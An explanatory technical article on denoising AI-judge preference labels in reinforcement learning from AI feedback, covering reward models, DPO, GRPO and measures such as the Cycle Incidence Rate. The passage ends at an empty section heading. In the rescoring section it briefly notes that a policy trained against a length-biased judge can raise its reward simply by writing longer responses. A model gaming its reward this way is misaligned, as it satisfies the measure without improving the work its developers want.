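# Denoising AI-generated preference labels in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

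## What are AI preference labels, and how do they become rewards?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using a second language model in place of a human rater. The model being trained, called the policy, writes two or more responses to the same prompt. The second model, called the judge, reads the responses and picks the better of two or declares a tie. Its verdict is called a preference label. A training algorithm converts the labels into rewards, which are numbers assigned to responses, and adjusts the policy to make responses with high rewards more likely.

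Some AI preference labels are wrong. An AI judge can pick one response on a first call and the other on a second, or favour longer responses regardless of their content. Training on the resulting rewards passes these errors on to the policy. Denoising methods find the wrong labels and remove them, outvote them or give them less weight. How well these methods work depends a good deal on how developers collect the labels and on the calculations that turn a label into a change in the policy.

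### Why a model does the judging

RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF suits goals that are hard to write down. For example, most people can say which of two summaries they prefer, though few could define a good summary.

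Human labels are slow and expensive to gather. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model compare responses using a list of written principles. They trained their reward model on a mixture of these AI preferences and human ones, but did not test one kind of label against the other. Lee, Phatale and colleagues pointed out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) that this left open whether AI labels could replace human ones.

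Lee and colleagues, at Google, ran the missing comparison between AI and human labels. They took datasets that already had human labels, had the model PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs, and trained small policies on each set of labels. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference between the two policies was statistically significant. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of responses from the policy trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% from the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

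These results are for finished policies and come from models that are now several generations old. They do not show that each AI label was correct, since two sets of labels can contain different errors and still train equally good policies.

AI judges give verdicts in different forms. In the Google experiments, the prompt contained instructions, the source text and two candidate responses, and ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities that the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. The result, such as 0.6 and 0.4, is a soft label, which keeps some of the judge's uncertainty. They also ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the position of a response can sway the judge. The judge in *MatrixReward* (2026) instead returns A, B or TIE for each of several written criteria.

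### Fitting a reward model

The oldest of the three main routes from label to training goes through a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, links those scores to the labels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

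Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that $y_1$ wins the comparison, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If $y_1$ scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73, and if it scores two points higher, 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

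Fitting adjusts $r$ until the formula assigns high probability to the labels in the dataset. If the labels are soft, the target for each pair is the judge's probability instead of a probability of 1 for the preferred response. The judge is not used after fitting. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well.

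One weakness is that the reward model learned from responses the policy wrote before training, and the policy soon writes differently. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model stale. They had the judge grade each new response from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model, and found that this matched or beat training with one.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on stored pairs and needs no separate reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact about the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn high reward without drifting far from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before training. The best possible policy for that goal gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the price of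 drifting. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to minimise, that contains the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

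The label determines which response is $y_w$, the winner, and which is $y_l$, the loser. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, assigns response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the reference model assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The term $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities, multiplied by $\beta$. Minimising the loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under the reference model.

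Developers choose which pairs to store. For one experiment in *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the best and the worst as the pair.

### Comparing a group of responses online

Online methods collect labels while training runs, on responses that the policy has just written. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from Shao and colleagues in 2024, samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and asks how each did against the rest of its group. With pairwise labels the simplest reward is the win rate. If response $i$ wins $w_i$ of its $G-1$ comparisons, then its reward $r_i$ and its group-relative advantage $A_i$ are

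$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{G-1}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The quantity that GRPO maximises, averaged over prompts, is

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

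Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy gives to token $t$ of that response, divided by the probability the policy gave it when generating the response. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$, so there is no gain from moving the policy far in a single update. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

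Suppose the policy writes four responses to the prompt "Why do we have leap years?" Response A gives the right reason, that the Earth takes about 365.24 days to circle the Sun, and adds the exception for century years. B gives the right reason in one sentence. C gives it in five padded paragraphs and wrongly claims that every century year is a leap year. D wrongly attributes leap years to the slowing of the Earth's rotation. Four responses make six pairs, and a judge that gets all six right picks A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D.

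| Response | Wins out of 3 | Win-rate reward | Group-relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373. A's reward is 0.5 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.5 divided by 0.373, or 1.34. GRPO applies that advantage to every token in A.

Win rates record order and not distance. Had the four responses been nearly identical, any full ranking of them would have produced the same four advantages, even though the judge would have had little to go on. If the judge had called every pair a tie, all four rewards would be equal and the prompt would teach the policy nothing. (The standard deviation would then be zero, and Liu and colleagues add a tiny constant to it to keep the division legal.)

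### Three kinds of wrong label

Liu and colleagues use measurement theory's distinction between random errors, which fluctuate, and systematic errors, which skew in one direction. Language models also make mistakes that are stable but specific to a single pair. These need their own category because the two main checks on labels treat them differently. One check is repeated judging, or calling the judge again on the same pair. The other looks for contradictions among labels on different pairs, above all preference cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits all three labels.

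A random error varies from call to call. Suppose the judge would pick B over C in eight of ten calls, but the training run makes only one call and gets C. Repeated judging could detect this error because most further calls would pick B. A contradiction check could detect it only if it completed a cycle, and here the six labels still fit the ranking A, C, B, D.

A pair-specific error is one the judge repeats whenever it compares the same two responses, but its errors across different pairs have no common direction. For example, the judge might misread A's remark about century years whenever it appears alongside C's false claim, and so pick C over A on every call. Repeated judging could not detect this error, but a contradiction check could, because picking C over A conflicts with the judge's preferences for A over B and B over C. If a run makes only one call per pair, nobody could tell from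 the label alone whether the error is pair-specific or random.

A systematic error shifts labels in the same direction across many pairs. A judge that favours length might rank C, a padded response, above both A and B, and do the same with padded responses to thousands of other prompts. Repeating the calls could not detect this error, because they would agree with one another, and neither could checking for cycles, because an ordering by length contains none. A bias towards whichever response comes first is an exception, because repeating the call with the order swapped reveals it.

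### Pairwise judging in current models

Liu and colleagues describe pairwise comparison as the de facto standard in RLAIF and cite the models Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 as examples. Both models' developers document using it, though their setups differ from the six-comparison example above.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that judges its own responses on tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. K2 ranks the responses by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. The developers keep training K2 as a judge on tasks whose answers they can verify. To compute the training signal, their algorithm subtracts the mean reward of all responses to the same prompt from each response's reward, but does not divide by the standard deviation.

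Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ responses takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, and judging each pair in both orders doubles that number. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses 16 responses per prompt, which would give 120 pairs, a number NVIDIA considered prohibitive. It instead arranges the responses in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons and puts every response in both positions. The judge gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and a separate ranking score breaks ties. A response's base reward is its average score over its two comparisons rather than a win rate. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) aggregates its scores in the same way.

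NVIDIA calls this RLHF, with some justification. A language model makes every judgment during the run, but the developers first trained that model partly on human preference data, so human labels and their errors influence its judgments indirectly.

The newest documented case is Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the developers stopped comparing responses in a circle and instead compared each one with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it. They used these comparisons to train a chat specialist, then trained the final model to imitate that specialist and several others.

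These layouts save calls but reduce redundancy. Sixteen comparisons in a circle can form only one cycle, which runs through all sixteen responses. Comparisons with a single fixed opponent cannot form any, so a contradiction check could not find errors in the Nemotron 3.5 labels. Methods that look for cycles need denser comparisons. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), for example, uses a judge trained on human privacy preferences to score every pair in the group.

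## How can label noise be measured when the right answer is unknown?

A developer can check a judge's verdicts on mathematics problems against known solutions. Most prompts in RLAIF have no known solution, so developers estimate the error rate indirectly. They compare the judge's labels with labels from people or stronger models, rerun the judge on the same pair, swap the order of the two responses, or count preference cycles. The estimates can differ several-fold for the same judge because each method detects only some kinds of error.

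### Agreement with people or stronger models

The most direct way to estimate label noise is to measure how often a judge's labels match those of a trusted source. In principle this detects random, pair-specific and systematic errors, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how accurate the source is.

Human raters often disagree with one another. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the judge Qwen2.5-Max on about 650 pairs of responses from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. Four people had labelled each pair. The judge agreed with the human raters 68.9% of the time, while the raters agreed among themselves 65.7% of the time. The remaining 31% of the judge's labels include some that are wrong and others on pairs where people's tastes differ, so 31% is not the judge's error rate.

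Using stronger models to supply the reference answers costs less than using people. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models decide whether a response met a written criterion, treated the majority verdict as correct, and scored two smaller judges against it. If two of the three voters make the same error, that error becomes the "correct" answer. One voter, GPT-OSS-120B, is a larger version of one of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B, so the two seem likely to share some errors.

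Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error the judges make. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured separately how often judges recognised criteria that a response met and how often they caught criteria that it failed. When the judges gave their verdict before the critique instead of after it, the first rate rose and the second fell. The judges had become more likely to judge a criterion as met, which a single accuracy figure could have shown as an improvement.

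### Calling the judge again

Label noise can be measured without an answer key by checking how often a judge agrees with itself across repeated calls. Zhang and colleagues called each judge five times on the same response and criterion, then averaged the agreement over the ten possible pairs of calls. If a judge departs from its usual verdict on 10% of calls, two calls agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

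Recent AI judges can be very consistent when asked the same narrow question repeatedly. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents that use computers, in which a language model voted three times on each check that ordinary code could not perform. All three votes matched in 97.5% of 19,419 judgments. One vote differed in each of the rest, so fewer than 1% of all votes were in the minority. Each check covered a single criterion, and choosing the better of two good essays probably produces more disagreement.

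A judge can repeat a pair-specific or systematic error on every call, so high agreement between calls does not show that the labels are correct. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes it choose its most probable output each time, which can push agreement close to 100% without correcting these errors.

Zhang and colleagues found a case in which agreement rose while accuracy fell. They compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Switching to ratings lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy in all four of its settings. It raised agreement between repeated calls in seven of the eight settings across both judges, and therefore in at least three of GPT-OSS-20B's four. The two formats need different formulas for agreement, so the size of the change means little, but a developer who looked only at repeatability would have picked the less accurate format.

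They also reworded the judge's instructions to be conservative, neutral or permissive, and counted how often a verdict stayed the same under all three versions. This can expose borderline verdicts that the judge repeats only when the wording doesn't change. But the test only measures stability, so a verdict that is consistently wrong would still pass.

### Swapping the order of the responses

If a judge picks the response shown first, and does so again after the two responses are swapped, its verdicts contradict each other. Either position influenced the verdicts or the judge made a random error on one of the calls. Repeating the calls in each order distinguishes these causes, because only position bias persists across repeats.

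In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old models, kept the same preference when two responses switched places. For each AlpacaEval instruction, the judges compared all three pairs of responses from three models, twice in each order. GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed at least one of its three preferences after a swap for over 96% of the instructions, while GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent.

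Swapping the order of two responses can only reveal a bias that depends on position. A judge that favours length will pass this test, because a padded response is just as long in second place as in first. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo produced some preference cycles even on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same after the swap, so counting cycles can detect inconsistencies that swapping misses.

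### Cycle Incidence Rate

Liu and colleagues proposed the Cycle Incidence Rate (CIR) to measure a judge's stability without knowing the correct labels.

1. For each prompt, the judge compares every pair of responses and returns a win, a loss or a tie.
2. The verdicts become a graph with one node for each response and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A tie gives no arrow, so no pair has more than one.
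3. An algorithm searches the graph for strongly connected components. These are sets of nodes in which a path along the arrows leads from any node to any other. A component with more than one node must contain a cycle, because the path out of a node and the path back form a loop.
4. CIR is the number of prompts with at least one such component, divided by the total number of prompts.

A prompt with two cycles counts once, the same as a prompt with one.

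Liu and colleagues measured CIR on RewardBench 2, which has one chosen response and three rejected ones for each prompt. GPT-5.2 had a CIR of 5.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest, at 8.2%. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the maximum as 6.7%, the value for Qwen3-32B, and do not explain the difference. All the judges they tested date from 2025, so these values may not hold for newer models.

Other definitions give very different numbers. Yu and colleagues compared each pair in both orders and drew arrows in both directions when the verdicts conflicted. They counted the share of responses, instead of prompts, that belonged to an inconsistent component. With seven responses per question, Qwen2.5-Max scored 67.96%. Suppose A beats B in both orders, but the verdicts on A against C and on B against C change with the order. Yu and colleagues would count all three responses as inconsistent. Under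 the rules for CIR, with the conflicting verdicts treated as ties, the graph has a single arrow and no cycle. The CIR result seems fairer here, since C may lie between A and B, too close to both for the judge to tell them apart.

### What a CIR of 5% means

A cycle rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many cycles a given error rate would produce. Suppose that three responses have a correct ranking of A, B, C, and that the judge labels each pair correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A contains one wrong label and has probability $p^2(1-p)$. The opposite cycle contains two wrong labels and has probability $p(1-p)^2$. Together they give

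$$P(\text{cycle}) = p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of 25% when $p$ is 0.5, so a judge that flips coins would look consistent on three prompts out of four. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity in 4% to 8% of the cases that Xu and colleagues examined, depending on which models had written the responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

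Four responses give six pairwise comparisons and 64 possible patterns of wins and losses. Only 24 of those patterns match a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle, so a judge that picks each winner by coin flip produces a cycle on 62.5% of prompts on average.

For a good judge, most cycles come from a single wrong label. In the leap year example, the correct ranking of the four answers is A, B, C, D. If the judge reverses A and B, the labels fit the ranking B, A, C, D, so there is no cycle. Reversing B and C, or C and D, also creates no cycle, because these pairs are adjacent in the ranking too. Reversing A and C does create a cycle, because A still beats B, B still beats C, and C now beats A. Reversing B and D, or A and D, also creates one. Three of the six possible single errors therefore create a cycle, so for a small flip rate $e$ the CIR is about $3e$.

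The table below shows the CIR for several flip rates, assuming that errors are independent, equally likely on every pair, and never ties.

| Flip rate | CIR, 3 responses | CIR, 4 responses | CIR, 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 19% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 34% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 13.8% | 65% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 25.4% | 88% |
| 50% (coin flips) | 25.0% | 62.5% | over 99.9% |

CIR rises steeply with the number of responses in a group. A judge with a flip rate of 2% would have a CIR of about 6% in groups of four and 34% in groups of eight, so Liu and colleagues used groups of four throughout their comparison. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.2's CIR implies a flip rate of about 1.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's implies about 2.9%.

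### Why accuracy and CIR disagree

Qwen3-32B, the judge that Liu and colleagues used for most of their training runs, had a CIR of 6.7% and an accuracy of 85.7%. The CIR implies a flip rate of a little over 2%, but 14.3% of the labels were wrong. If those errors were independent and spread evenly over all pairs, the CIR would be about 34%, five times the measured value.

Ties may account for part of the gap. In one caption, Liu and colleagues say their accuracy figure excludes ties, but their algorithm counts a tie as a failure to pick the chosen response. On average, about 8% of comparisons ended in a tie. If ties were equally common among the comparisons used for accuracy, and were counted as failures, only about 6% of labels would be true reversals. Independent errors at that rate, with 8% ties, would still produce a CIR of around 15%.

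Errors may also occur mostly between responses of similar quality. Reversing one pair of neighbours in the ranking never creates a cycle, but reversing two pairs can, as when the judge reverses A with B and also B with C. Suppose that 14.3% of the labels are wrong and that every error falls on one of the three neighbouring pairs. Each of those pairs would then have a flip rate of 28.6%, and the CIR would be 14%, which is well below 34% but still twice the measured value.

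The third explanation is that wrong labels on the same prompt tend to agree with one another. Suppose a judge never contradicts itself but ranks the chosen response second on 43% of prompts. It gets one of three scored comparisons wrong on each of those prompts, so 14.3% of its labels are wrong, yet its CIR is zero. Systematic error has this effect, for example when a judge ranks responses by length. A judge could also produce it by misreading one response and marking it down in every comparison.

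Pair-specific errors that fall on unrelated pairs create cycles at the same rate as random errors, so the 2% estimate covers both. Pair-specific errors could help explain the gap only if they occurred mostly between neighbouring responses or were consistent with other errors on the same prompt.

The two figures also cover different comparisons. Accuracy uses the three comparisons between the chosen response and each rejected one. CIR uses those and the three comparisons among the rejected responses, for which RewardBench 2 gives no correct order. If the rejected responses are harder for the judge to rank against each other, this would raise the CIR without affecting accuracy, which makes the low CIR more puzzling. Nobody has yet analyzed Qwen3-32B's errors in enough detail to determine which explanation matters most, but the figures are hard to explain without a substantial share of wrong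 labels that agree with one another.

All of these calculations assume that a correct ranking exists. Where responses are better in different ways, some cycles may reflect a real conflict between criteria.

### How a prompt can lower CIR

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with four judging prompts, which they labelled P2 to P5.

| Prompt | Instructions | CIR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | Five detailed, weighted criteria; prefer a clear winner | 6.7% | 85.7% |
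| P5 | Short instructions; prefer a clear winner | 6.3% | 84.2% |
| P3 | Four criteria, safety first; prefer a clear winner | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| P4 | The same four criteria; declare a tie if in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% |

Across the four prompts, CIR rose with accuracy, so the more accurate judges were also less consistent, though Liu and colleagues describe accuracy and stability as separate dimensions of quality.

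P3 and P4 make the best comparison because their wording is almost identical apart from the instruction about ties. Asking for ties in doubtful cases cut the CIR by more than half and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Both effects follow from the scoring. A tie adds no arrow to the graph, so it cannot be part of a cycle. If a tie also counts as a failure to pick the chosen response, it reduces accuracy, even when the judge would otherwise have picked the wrong one. (The fall in accuracy is itself a sign that ties did count as failures. With ties excluded, one would expect a cautious prompt to raise accuracy, since it leaves out the doubtful pairs.)

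A lower CIR can mean that a judge makes fewer errors or only that it calls more ties. A judge that calls every pair a tie has a CIR of zero. Developers comparing judges by CIR should also report each judge's tie rate and preferably its accuracy on the pairs it did not call ties. Measures that treat ties differently can move the other way. Yu and colleagues drew each tie as arrows in both directions between the two responses, and their measure rose when they let the judge call ties.

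### Comparing score differences with rescoring noise

Detecting cycles requires pairwise comparisons, but many judges score each response individually. For these judges, a developer can check whether scores vary much more across different responses than they do when the judge scores the same response again.

Suppose one judge gives the four leap-year answers 9, 7, 4 and 2, and another gives them 7, 7, 6 and 6. If each judge scores the answers again, its scores move by about a point. The first judge's ranking would usually stay the same, but the second judge's could easily change. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. The second judge's one-point gap becomes advantages of +1 and −1, almost as large as those from the first judge's seven-point range.

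*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a similar condition in a theoretical analysis of judges that weigh the interests of several people. Judge error affects GRPO when it is large relative to the true differences in reward within a group. The paper estimates this error by scoring one response under variations that leave the meaning unchanged.

This test is useful because it measures noise against the differences that the policy will learn from. The same half-point variation may be harmless early in training, when responses vary widely, but serious later if they become more alike. However, the test cannot detect systematic errors. A judge that reliably gives longer responses higher scores will pass, because its scores differ widely between responses and change little on rescoring. The reward may then rise during training because the policy has learned to write longer responses.

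## How does a wrong label change what the policy learns?

Random labeling errors mostly weaken the training signal, while systematic errors teach the policy false preferences. The harm also depends on how the training method uses the labels. Reward models and DPO train on stored labels, so the same errors recur on every pass through the data. GRPO collects new labels at each step, but it can turn a tiny or nonexistent difference between responses into a full-size update.

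### How flips change a reward model

Suppose that an error-free judge would pick $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $q$, and that each label then flips with probability $e$, whichever response won. The reward model sees $y_1$ win with probability

$$q' = (1-e)q + e(1-q) = e + (1-2e)q$$

If $q$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.2, then $q'$ is 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.20 points between the two scores, and 0.74 to a gap of 1.05, so the flips cut the gap by about half. The same response still scores higher, because at any flip rate below 50%, $q'$ is above 0.5 exactly when $q$ is. At a flip rate of 50%, $q'$ is 0.5 for every pair and the labels contain no information.

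Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps the most. At a flip rate of 20%, a gap of 0.41 points becomes 0.24, but a gap of 4.60 becomes 1.35, and no gap can exceed 1.39 however clear the preference. Suppose a good answer should beat a clumsy one by 2.20 points and a dangerous one by 4.60. From those two comparisons the reward model learns gaps of 1.05 and 1.35, so it penalises the dangerous answer only slightly more than the clumsy one. Comparing the two bad answers directly would restore some of the difference.

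Judges probably mislabel some pairs more often than others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labellers who err most often when two responses are similar in quality. The chance of a correct label is $\sigma(k\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in true score and $k$ is the labeller's reliability. These errors distort a reward model less than uniform random flips do, because the label probabilities still follow the Bradley-Terry formula. With enough data, the fitted scores are the true scores multiplied by $k$, which scales every gap between responses by the same factor.

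### Why limited data makes flips worse

A reward model would converge to 0.74 only with unlimited labels. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so the target for that pair is either 1 or 0, and a large network can memorise the wrong labels.

In the DPO loss, let $z$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$, which measures how far the policy already favours the labelled winner. Each pair's gradient has a weight proportional to $\sigma(-z)$. Once the policy favours the better response by 2, a correctly labelled pair has $z = 2$ and a weight of 0.12, while a mislabelled pair has $z = -2$ and a weight of 0.88. If 10% of the pairs are mislabelled, they then carry about 45% of the total weight, so further passes over the data go largely into fitting the errors.

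Errors can also spread from one pair to another, because a reward model infers how A compares with B from how each compares with a third response, K. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which a model assigns probability 0.9999 to A beating K and 0.02 to K beating B. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that A beats B with probability 0.995. If the first probability is 0.9801 instead, the implied probability falls to 0.50. Flipping 2% of the labels that compare A with K would produce that drop.

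More labels help, but the number needed rises steeply with the flip rate, $e$. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analysed DPO and two related losses under the realistic assumption that training stops after a limited number of steps. When the preferred and rejected cases are hard to tell apart, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Relative to clean labels, this is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times as many at 30%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

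With a large dataset, training can tolerate a lot of label noise. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong and stayed wrong throughout training. The results still followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely. The paper suggests that training on noisy labels takes more samples before the errors average out.

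### Experiments with injected errors

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels by flipping a chosen share of labels they treat as correct. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind on language models in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. A small policy, T5-Large, wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped the responses into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its labels as correct. They then added errors at rates from 5% to 50% and trained the policy on the result with DPO. Finally, they used the same reward model to compare the trained policy's responses with those of the starting policy.

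When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, 10 percentage points more noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the policy beat its starting version more than half the time, but training on completely random labels made the policy worse. The steeper decline at high noise is consistent with Im and Li's formula, in which going from 40% to 45% noise quadruples the number of labels needed.

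Gao and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model and a higher rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. Neither generally reduced the damage, and higher dropout made the results significantly worse.

T5-Large has 770 million parameters and was already small in 2024, so these numbers are mostly of historical interest. All the injected errors were also independent of one another, or came from independent errors in the scores. A real judge's errors may be biased in the same direction, so the result doesn't show that a judge with 25% wrong labels is safe to use.

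Im and Li ran similar tests on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, with flip rates from 0% to 50%. They used data from Anthropic's evaluations of model behaviour and measured how often the trained model preferred the right answer on new examples. For a behaviour where the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example were far apart, accuracy held up until the flip rate was high. For one where the representations were close together, accuracy soon began to fall in a nearly straight line. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the examples better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model did worse on both measures. The damage therefore doesn't depend on the flip rate alone. The tests measured how well the model recognised the right answer, which may not predict the quality of long written responses, and they covered only training on stored labels.

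### How noise reverses an advantage

In GRPO, a labeling error can weaken the training signal or even change the sign of a response's group-relative advantage, so that training makes a good response less likely. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* derives the probability of a sign change for judges that give scores.

Suppose the judge's score for response $j$ is its true reward plus a random error with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$, independent of the errors on the other responses. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each score. This leaves the true gap from the mean, $\Delta_j$, plus the response's own error minus the average error in the group. That remaining error has variance $\sigma_\xi^2(1-1/G)$, slightly below $\sigma_\xi^2$ because each response's error is also part of the average. The sign is correct unless the remaining error outweighs $\Delta_j$ in the opposite direction. If errors follow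 a normal distribution,

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{|\Delta_j|}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true gaps within the group divided by $\sigma_\xi^2$. The table gives the chance of a wrong sign in groups of eight. The first column of results follows the paper's own calculation, and the second applies the same formula to a response half as far from the mean.

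| Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong sign, one standard deviation from the mean | Wrong sign, half a standard deviation from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 35% |
| 1 | 14% | 30% |
| 4 | 2% | 14% |

A ratio of 1 is plausible. Three recent judges scored reworded or rearranged versions of the same travel plans from 1 to 10. For the better plans written for five people, the variance across versions was 1.28, a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. A group of such plans would have a ratio of 1 if their true scores also had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

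The paper calls its figures a best case, partly because errors on responses to the same prompt are correlated. Correlated errors do no harm if they are the same for every response to a prompt, because subtracting the group mean removes them. They do harm when they affect only some of the responses, such as when the judge gives padded responses extra points.

For pairwise labels, the chance that an advantage has the wrong sign can be calculated exactly. In the leap-year example, the four answers A, B, C and D share six wins, so the mean is always 1.5 and an answer with two or more wins gets a positive advantage. If each label flips with probability 10%, A gets a negative advantage 2.8% of the time and B 17.2% of the time. C wrongly gets a positive advantage 17.2% of the time and D 2.8% of the time. The average chance of a wrong sign across the four answers is therefore 10%, and it equals the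 flip rate at any flip rate. Comparing every pair moves the wrong signs towards the middle of the ranking, where advantages are smaller, but doesn't reduce their share here.

### Full-size updates from pure noise

Now suppose the four answers are equally good and the judge ranks them at random. Their wins minus losses are 3, 1, −1 and −3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(9+1+1+9)/4} = 2.24$, so the group-relative advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are the same advantages the answers received when A really was the best and D was wrong, so the policy gets a full-size update even though the labels contain no information.

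Random labels don't always form a ranking, but without ties the update is always full-size. Four answers cannot share six wins equally, so some rewards differ from the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences to a fixed overall size. The same is true of any group with an even number of responses. In these groups, the update can be smaller only if ties give every response the same reward.

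Leaving out the division, as Kimi K2's developers do, solves this problem for scores but not for win rates. If a judge scores four answers 7.1, 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8, the differences are tiny, and without the division the update is tiny too. Win rates depend only on the order of the answers, so they would still be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation can give a single error an especially large effect. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) shows that the standard deviation is then $\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)}$, where $\bar r$ is the share of responses with a reward of 1, so it shrinks as the rewards become more uniform. If all eight answers to a hard question are wrong but the judge accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. When the judge correctly accepts four answers out of eight,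 each gets only +1. A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers would accept at least one in 57% of groups where all eight are wrong.

### Which errors average out

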